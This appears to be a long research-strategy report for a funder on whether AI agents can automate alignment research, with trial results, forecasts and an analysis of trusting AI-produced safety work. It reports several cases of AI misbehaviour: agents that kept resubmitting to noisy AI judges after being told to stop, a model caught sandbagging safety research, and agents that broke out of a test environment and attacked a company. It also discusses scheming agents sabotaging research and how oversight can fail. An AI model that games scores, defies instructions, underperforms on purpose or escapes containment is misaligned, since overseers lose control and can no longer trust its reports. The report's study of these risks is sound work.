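In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model's tabular input data has drifted from what the model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional computing time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

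They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, so engineering was not the problem. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

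The agents made mistakes once those hypotheses ran into problems. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. They also ignored instructions about paper length and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

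Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and they disclosed that this could affect their interpretation. Stronger models have since come out. The detailed records of what the agents did are more informative than the two grades, because they show the agents failing in the same way on different questions.

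Two larger studies looked at proposals instead of finished projects. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers available in 2025, then compared them with what people published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Proposals that matched no human paper may have been good ideas that people missed, but experts rated them the weakest in blind reviews.

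Africa expected AI to take over execution while people continued to decide which questions to ask. In these results, the agents could identify sensible topics and run the experiments, but they were poor at the steps in between, choosing a particular approach and replacing it when it failed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tested how well models judge AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements and rated the proposals again. The test used 92 pairs in which they judged one proposal clearly better. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 60% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it's unclear how much better than guessing the model did.

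Human judgement is also an unreliable standard. Baig and colleagues reported only 53% agreement between researchers before the discussions. A funder who keeps people selecting projects should probably let them discuss the projects before they vote.

Experience outside the big companies has been mixed. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on work at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents competed for the best score. In the most successful, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then designed harder tests and produced a useful result. When the researchers repeated the run, the agents did much the same. This is one of the few signs that AI can design good measures as well as score well on them, although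 the agents began with a clear goal.

In the least successful project, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that identical drafts received different scores, so they kept resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score, even after the researchers told them to stop. The researchers suspect that the task encouraged this because it fixed the post's conclusion in advance.

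### Why activity is not progress

AI companies can observe far more research than outside experimenters can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

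An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends the day on a failed repair adds as much to the total as one that finds an important result. Agents can also run in parallel while one person waits for all of them, so the ratio can rise just because people start more agents. The ratio roughly tripled over a summer when OpenAI also paused some training for safety reasons.

The parts of research that agents do not speed up also limit the gain. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent writing code and running experiments and four spent deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents made the first part ten times faster, the project would still take 4.6 weeks, so it would go only a little more than twice as fast, however many agent-workdays it used. OpenAI similarly warns that the least automatable tasks will become the bottleneck and that computing power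 may also limit progress. Its researchers now run more experiments each, but they also have far more computing power than in 2025.

Other figures in the same document are more useful to a funder. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. But success rates generally rose between January and July, and OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. None of the figures separates alignment from the rest of the company's research, and "researcher" includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

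### A proposed benchmark for safety research

No broad test yet measures how good each new model is at alignment research. On 22 November 2026, frmsaul proposed that the field build one, provisionally named AISafetyResearchBench. Narrow tests exist, including the interpretability benchmark and AuditBench, which covers methods for auditing models. AI companies also measure such abilities privately. Researchers could use a public benchmark to decide which tasks to give to which model, and frmsaul hopes that companies would compete for the highest score.

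Testing models on alignment research could also expose sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. So a low score may mean that a model is unwilling to help rather than unable. Comparing its results on safety research with those on similar non-safety work could help distinguish the two.

The proposal is for "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can check by looking at a single number. Frmsaul acknowledges that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and that it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Such a benchmark would make the existing evidence more systematic, but mostly for work that AI already does well. The imaginary foundation might add more by funding harder items, such as choosing between two proposed measures of deception,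 than by funding another set of tasks with ready-made scores.

### What the foundation could hand over now

The table applies these results to the foundation's work. The last column contains illustrative suggestions.

| Work | Evidence by December 2026 | What the foundation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing failures that have several good benchmarks | Automatable on small models, with one promising trial on a large one | Pay for agent runs, and for people to test the results on new data |
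| Designing experiments for a fixed problem with quick feedback | Automatable on a small set of tasks | Let its researchers delegate this by default |
| Interpretability | Partly automatable: agents find likely features but are poor at finding ones that change behaviour | Use agents to suggest candidates and people to confirm them |
| Open-ended projects | Agents did the engineering but failed at the research | Keep a person in charge of each project's direction |
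| Choosing between research proposals | Best model somewhat above chance | Keep people on the selection panel |
| Designing new measures of alignment | Barely tested, with one encouraging run | Fund people to do it, with small AI trials alongside |
| Long-horizon theory | Untested in these studies | Make no cuts on the strength of this evidence |

The foundation spends $300,000 per researcher-year, which would pay for about 16 projects the size of the weak-to-strong study. But it would struggle to find 16 alignment problems with measures good enough to justify those projects. It could move one or two of its 25 researcher-years of execution into agent runs now, and some of the others into designing measures for later runs.

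The rows in which AI did badly will go out of date sooner than the others. Kirgis and colleagues used models from the middle of 2026, and a stronger model might already pass their test. A newer model is much less likely to lose the ability to reduce sycophancy on a public benchmark, although it might hide that ability. The foundation should therefore repeat such a test with the best model it can get before paying for several years of work that assumes AI cannot run an open-ended project. It can afford to do so, since each attempt requires $3,000 in model fees, plus computing time and a few days of an expert's attention.

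## Judging whether AI help would arrive before dangerous systems

By late 2026, AI agents could reduce alignment failures that had good public tests, but they had done badly on open-ended projects. Whether they improve soon enough depends on four things that a planner can vary:

- The help date is when AI can do useful alignment research on problems that nobody has yet turned into a score.
- The danger date is when a misaligned system could do irreversible harm.
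- The gap is the time from the help date to the danger date. It is negative if the danger comes first.
- The share is how much of the available AI labour goes to alignment during the gap.

A rough measure of the help is the length of the gap times the number of researchers the AI is equivalent to times the share of that labour spent on safety. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours that a company whose AI was equal to 100,000 very able people might use the equivalent of only 100 on safety. Over a 12-month gap that comes to 100 researcher-years, two and a half times what the imaginary foundation can pay for in two years. Using 5% of the AI labour would give 5,000. Halving the gap would only halve either figure, so the share could matter much more than a few months' difference in timing.

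Some research has to happen in sequence, so 5,000 researchers working for a year may well achieve less than 100 working for 50 years. The calculation ignores this, and it also counts untrustworthy research as if it were sound.

### Which research AI speeds up first

Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* contrasts two worlds. In the first, AI speeds up capabilities research by a factor of ten in 2030, so models improve as much in one year as they did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research gets no large speed-up until 2032 because it depends more on new ideas and offers fewer clear signs of progress. In the second, AI helps researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030. Extra AI labour does little for capabilities research until 2032 because that work still depends mainly on larger computing systems. By then, researchers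 have already solved important safety problems.

The dates are illustrative, and Wehner forecasts only the order. To forecast it, Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, each from 1 to 10, where 10 means easiest for AI to speed up. The scores combine Wehner's judgement with ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The table shows the average for each group.

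| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plentiful data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

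The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, so Wehner expects something closer to the first world. A team trying to make training cheaper can measure the saving, and developers can train an AI directly on that measure, while an alignment theorist may not know for years whether an idea was right. Capabilities researchers have also published more papers and code for an AI to learn from. But compute limits favor safety, because testing a new way to train a large model takes a lot of compute, and extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips.

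The effects of feedback and compute almost cancel out, so the smaller factors determine the order. If safety research had feedback as good as capabilities research has, and nothing else changed, its average would rise to 6.39, nearly equal to that of capabilities research. This is another reason to fund better measures of alignment, since a funder can do little about how much compute capabilities research needs.

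The two groups' scores also overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and AI control, which limits the harm an untrusted AI can do, scored 5.78. Both scored higher than improving the algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, at 5.37. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Some safety research could therefore speed up early even if alignment theory lags.

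Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it depends heavily on the weights. The forecast leaves out how easily many agents can share the work. A general advance in AI might also speed up every field at nearly the same time. One commenter objected that capabilities research has also depended on rare insights, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wehner agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if the next big advance needed another such insight.

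#### Evidence that capabilities research is speeding up

The first half of Wehner's first world may already have begun. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

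A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments, and Cotra's simple model gives them equal importance:

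rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, two to three times the progress requires four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

The same labour might do more for alignment, where many experiments need less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that labour counted for 80% of the inputs instead of half, as in Cotra's model. Ten times the labour would then yield 6.3 times the research instead of 3.2 times. This assumes that AI is equally good at alignment and capabilities work. METR's estimate is for capabilities, so alignment research may have sped up by more or less.

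### How long crunch time might last

Crunch time is the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but is still under human control. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a default in which about 12 months pass between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. Cotra hopes companies would use those months to move AI labour from building stronger models to protecting people from them. AI systems could help align their successors, find and fix weaknesses in critical software, or prepare defences against engineered diseases.

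Cotra thinks the plan works only if crunch time would last at least six months to a year even without a drastic slowdown, and people can see it coming. If AI became vastly more capable than people within days or weeks of passing some threshold, nobody could respond in time.

Even a long crunch time could be useless if AI became very good at AI research but stayed poor at everything else. In Wehner's first world, crunch time starts in 2030 and substantial help with alignment arrives in 2032. If the danger date were 2031, people would have a year of crunch time but no gap in which to use AI for alignment. Cotra thinks this could happen. But much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and Cotra's friends in the field already get large speed-ups from AI. Developers could also use AI that is good at AI research to develop the skills it lacks.

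Crunch time could be shortened by a feedback loop in which faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the following year, and Cotra calculated in November that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Shortages of chips or good ideas could slow the process, as could caution. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on developers' confidence that they can monitor their systems. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

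If a clear warning came, Cotra would vote to stretch the one-year transition to ten years or longer. Cotra would rather developers advance slowly than stop for ten years and then advance all at once, because they could use each modest improvement for safety before making the next.

People also disagree about how fast AI could change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon but think it will transform the world slowly. If they are right, AI help could arrive many years before dangerous systems, even if that help comes soon.

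### Whether companies would use the time for alignment

The companies' plans could fail because alignment proves too hard or because scheming systems refuse to help. Cotra thinks the plans are more likely to fail because the companies never make a large switch from capabilities to safety. They will face pressure from competitors, and they have made no firm commitments about what share of AI labour would go to safety.

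Critics of these plans draw a similar conclusion from how AI companies use people. The companies already employ many capable researchers but assign only a small minority of them to alignment, and the critics see no reason why they would use human-level AI differently. The first company to build it will probably have a rival a few months behind, so it can still argue, as companies do today, that it would lose its lead by slowing down. A company might answer that today's models are not yet dangerous enough to justify a change, but the critics would find this more convincing if the company were already putting safety first.

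Defenders reply that the share of research effort spent on alignment may not need to rise. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, 50 of them on alignment. If it later has AI equal to 100,000 researchers and again assigns 5% to alignment, its alignment workforce grows a hundredfold, to the equivalent of 5,000 researchers, as the problem becomes harder and more urgent. The added labor may also help alignment more than capabilities, because compute shortages hold capabilities research back more.

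This reply works best if aligning the next generation takes a roughly fixed amount of research. If the amount needed grows as fast as capabilities do, the other 95,000 AI researchers create new problems as quickly as the 5,000 can solve them. The reply also requires the company to keep 5% of its AI researchers on alignment despite competition. In Cotra's example, the share is only 0.1%, or 100 out of 100,000.

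The critics, in turn, assume that companies will respond to future dangers much as they respond to present ones. A little evidence against this comes from OpenAI, which, according to Kahn, paused some training in 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI was reacting to an attack that had already happened, and pausing some training is different from moving most AI labour to alignment.

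An outside funder has little control over the share, but it can make a larger share easier to use by preparing problem statements and tests in advance. Without them, a company that decides to switch may lose part of a short crunch time working out what to assign.

### Forecasts in late 2026

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, one of the few dated targets from a developer. Kahn describes the researcher as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to self-improving AI that remains aligned.

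Some outside forecasters expect that ability sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

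Others remain doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, on 27 November. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosive acceleration in AI within about three years above 50%, and Erdil put it at 10 to 20%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

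*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed in April and May, gave a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person, which is a different milestone from an automated AI researcher. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can double or triple their median timeline. Definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed when they discussed the same scenario face to face.

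Forecasts have also moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automating software engineering at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. Less than three months later, METR's report led the same forecasters to predict a superhuman researcher in 2027. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would already be this fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

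Forecasts of faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated its pace, and the forecasters with the best records on world politics underestimated it even more. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well. If the same factor applied to OpenAI's 18-month goal from September 2026, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This extends a rule about short forecasts to a much longer one, but it is a reasonable test case.

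None of these forecasts is directly about when AI could help with alignment research. An AI that can replace a company's researchers might still be poor at alignment theory, and AI might become useful for alignment before it can replace everyone.

### Planning on a broad range of dates

A planner could take this disagreement as a reason to use a broad distribution instead of choosing a side. Many of the well-informed people who disagree are also very uncertain individually. Even Kokotajlo, already known for expecting powerful AI soon, had a wide forecast in March 2026 for when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. The median was 2030, which would have been a poor summary on its own because the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to after 2050.

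A funder who thinks dangerous AI systems could arrive at any time within a wide range of dates should plan for both early and late arrival, rather than assume whichever date is convenient. The funder can't wait for more certainty, because it may come only when the systems arrive. Early dates deserve extra attention because they leave the least time to prepare. Plans for late dates should allow for the leading companies, governments and methods of building AI to be different by then.

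The chance of being too late reduces the value of a slow project, but often by less than people expect. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory programme would take five years to produce results, and that there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then. If the programme would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80% of its full value. If November's forecasts raised that estimate to 60%, it would keep 40%. The programme could still be the best option for a researcher whose next-best project is worth a third of the programme's full value, but not for one who has a project worth half of it that would produce results within a year.

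The distribution is earlier after the November evidence, but still wide. The foundation needs a plan that does reasonably well whether help arrives in mid-2027, with the danger date a year later, or useful help takes until 2040. In the first case, research data and problem statements started now would be ready in time, but a two-year programme to train reviewers would finish about six months too late.

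### Ranges for a stress test

The foundation can turn these disagreements into ranges and test many combinations of values. It should choose the help date and the gap first, calculate the danger date from them, and discard any combination that puts the danger date in the past. Some of the uncertainties are probably correlated. Companies in a close race may have both a short crunch time and a low share of AI labour on alignment, so the test should include that combination even if each part seems unlikely. The ranges below are illustrative and deliberately wide, so that they include possibilities informed people take seriously, but this doesn't mean every value is equally likely.

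| Uncertainty | Range to test | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Help date for open-ended alignment research | 2027 to 2040 | From the earliest forecasts of an automated researcher to Erdil's median for full automation |
| Gap from help date to danger date | −2 to +10 years | The two-year lag in Wehner's first world, and a ten-year transition |
| Danger date | 2027 to 2050 | Calculated from the two rows above |
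| Length of crunch time | A few weeks to 10 years | A sudden jump in ability, or a deliberate slowdown |
| Pace of capabilities progress compared with the pace before automation | 1.1 to 10 times | METR's lowest estimate, and the speed-up in Wehner's worlds |
| AI's speed-up of alignment research compared with capabilities research | A quarter as large to twice as large | Poor feedback slows alignment, and scarce compute slows capabilities |
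| Share of AI labour on alignment | 0.1% to 50% | Cotra's pessimistic example, and an agreement to devote half of all compute to safety |
| Amount of alignment research needed | Fixed, or growing as fast as capabilities | The main disagreement over whether a constant share is enough |

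## Judging whether AI-produced alignment research can be trusted

Thousands of researcher-years of AI help would be of little use if much of the research were wrong, and could do harm if nobody noticed the errors. For example, a company might hold back its next model because it cannot tell whether the model is safe. If AIs then produced a convincing but mistaken case that the model is safe, and the company released it, the company would have done better without their help.

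Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this outcome from a less dangerous failure, in which people and AI find no way to align the next model but know they have failed. They argue that false confidence could arise even if the AI agents are not trying to deceive. A scheming agent could also sabotage the research, and catching that would take stricter checks than catching honest mistakes.

### From single results to a safety assessment

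Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. The research on a new agent ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the agent is not scheming. Developers can rely on this assessment only if it is calibrated, meaning that dangers rated at 1% turn out to be real about 1% of the time. If the new agent will do alignment research, the developers must also estimate whether people will be able to check that research well enough to assess the agent's successor.

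Producing an assessment involves both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have a clear standard of success. Fuzzy tasks lack such a standard, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does.

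The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

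In alignment research, one such task is deciding what a measurement shows. Nobody can safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of small models trained to misbehave. They then judge how much these substitutes reveal about the powerful model. If agents learn from people's judgements, they also learn people's mistakes, which human reviewers will tend to miss in the agents' work.

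### Ten tests that share a flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even if every result in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The remaining risk is very low if the papers are independent, but much higher if all ten assume the same wrong theory of why models behave as they do.

Suppose a model passes ten tests, each of which would miss a certain serious flaw 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten would miss the flaw is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If they always fail together, the chance is still 20%, because the other nine tests add no evidence beyond the first.

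The tests don't have to overlap completely for this to matter. Suppose the ten tests have a 5% chance of sharing a mistaken assumption that makes them all miss the flaw, and otherwise fail independently. Even if each test misses the flaw 20% of the time overall, all ten miss it about 5% of the time, which is roughly 500,000 times as often as if they were fully independent.

The company wants to know how likely a model that passes the tests is to have the flaw. Suppose the company put the chance at 30% before testing, and the tests never raise a false alarm. These figures are illustrative.

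| How the tests fail | Chance that all ten miss the flaw | Chance that a model with ten passes has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 23 million |
| Together 5% of the time, otherwise independently | 5% | 2% |
| Always together | 20% | 8% |

A company willing to accept a 1% risk would release the model if it believed the tests were independent. If the tests always fail together, the true risk is 8%. Without the tests, the company would have estimated the risk at 30% and held the model back.

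Papers can share flaws because the same AI model produced them, because their human reviewers have the same biases, or because a whole field relies on the same methods. The flaws they share can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable. A company could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would be easier to combine than the full set, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

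#### Using different models as checkers

An obvious precaution is to have different AI models check the work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their individual error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

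chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One experiment tested 15 models on true and false statements, using both the models' own answers and probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. By calculation, if two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, that drop would reduce the share of false claims both miss from about 10% to 8%. Lowering each checker's miss rate to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce that share to about 7%. Mixing families helped even less in the experiment itself. It lowered the share both missed from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

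A funder should therefore care more about how accurate the checkers are than about whether they come from different companies. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so better checkers may also be more likely to miss the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

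Reviewers can catch some errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must have made the same mistake. The method takes little effort, but it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

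### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human research also contains errors and shared assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems to be worse in AI research, partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Such training removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a related tendency in today's models, which on difficult tasks seem to aim at appearing successful, possibly at the expense of other goals.

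Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one agent are likely to share more blind spots than a group of human researchers would. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and eventually their arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow. If agents start to design the measures too, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve the score on it.

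These are reasons to expect a difference, but they don't measure it. How much they matter depends on whether later research would expose the errors in time, as it often does in other sciences. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains why alignment may be different. Researchers can usually choose between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug in a dish is safe but reveals only a little about its effects on patients, while giving it to patients is more informative but could kill them.

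In capabilities research, direct tests are usually safe enough. Developers who want an AI to make money can let it trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and then let it run a company. They might lose a lot, but they could try again. They can eventually answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, by seeing how the next model does on benchmarks. The most direct test of alignment research is to release a very powerful AI and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests, such as whether reviewers like the research, may not show whether it would prevent one.

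One commenter on the note replied that AI has so far improved in small steps, with shorter and shorter gaps between models. If that continues, lessons from one model are more likely to hold for the next. The note treats this as one of the main disagreements, along with how much can be learned about models more capable than people from experiments on today's models.

### Automating the checkable work first

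Carlsmith is more hopeful, because people can check some alignment research much better than the rest. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, such as Anthropic's benchmark-based studies, people look only at the score. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a theory fits the data and predicts new results, or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. People have a good record of settling questions in normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy or in predicting the distant future.

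Much alignment research is normal science under this definition. For example, researchers found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways. Others can repeat that experiment and test explanations of the result. Alignment researchers can also inspect and change any part of a model, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, and many of their experiments finish quickly. Carlsmith therefore expects AI to be able to take over empirical alignment research first. Large numbers of AIs could then work on better ways for people to judge conceptual research.

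Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and asking physicists from other fields to reach them with the AI's help. If a way of working with the AI reliably got them to the right answer, it might also help people judge other work beyond their expertise. Researchers could run a similar test on forecasting with an AI trained only on data from before a certain date. Philosophy is harder to test because its large questions have no agreed answers, but philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong.

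An alignment MVP also needs to be only as good as the best human experts, so checking its work should be more like reviewing a colleague's work than a superintelligence's. Carlsmith admits that the comparison has limits, because people usually know that a colleague is trying to get things right and may not know this about an AI. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, but a sufficiently capable AI could.

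### Judgement inside experiments

The main objection to Carlsmith's plan is that empirical work requires many conceptual judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of agents that automatically search a model for bad behaviour. The agents must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. If they choose badly, the experiment can run without errors and still provide no evidence about the danger.

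*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement. It paired experiments from published machine-learning papers with altered versions that each had one serious flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The alteration typically changed about 2% of the text. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder design both times. Claude Opus 5 did so for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

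In practice, reviewers rarely have a flawless version of the study they are checking to compare it with. When Opus 5 rated each design separately, it gave the sounder one a higher score only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models often identified the flaw but then classed it as standard practice, or wrongly treated extra detail as rigour. Two models that did poorly on the harder pairs did much better when told which type of flaw to look for, which suggests that a good checklist would help AI reviewers.

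The test was harder than a random sample of research, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models found easy. Human reviewers' verdicts also suggest that about 14% of the pairs were invalid, so some of the models' apparent errors were not errors. Stronger models now exist, and Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing experiments in *TasteVal*. But in that test the model saw results and could correct a poor design, whereas the models in *Tampered ML* had to recognise the flaw before anyone ran the experiment.

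Carlsmith accepts that empirical research requires judgement but replies that physics and biology require it too, and have still made steady progress. Carlsmith also concedes that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since it must cover situations that nobody has tested. In a talk at Anthropic, posted as *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith compared this with rocket engineering and nuclear safety, where engineers extend a detailed understanding of what they have tested to cases they have not, without needing much philosophy. The work needed to automate conceptual research may also be mainly empirical, just as people could build an AI physicist without doing much physics themselves.

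The reply shows that evidence can support conclusions about untested cases. It deals less well with the lack of safe trial and error, because rocket engineers could learn from uncrewed rockets that exploded. Carlsmith also allows that building an alignment MVP might require conceptual advances that no experiment can check beforehand.

### Two unfinished remedies

Both sides want agents that do good work on hard-to-supervise tasks and think that training on human approval alone won't produce them. They look to generalisation and scalable oversight as remedies.

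#### Generalisation

Developers could train an agent on tasks that people can check, then rely on its skill carrying over to tasks that people can't check. Suppose they want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn what makes models honest or dishonest. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict their results.

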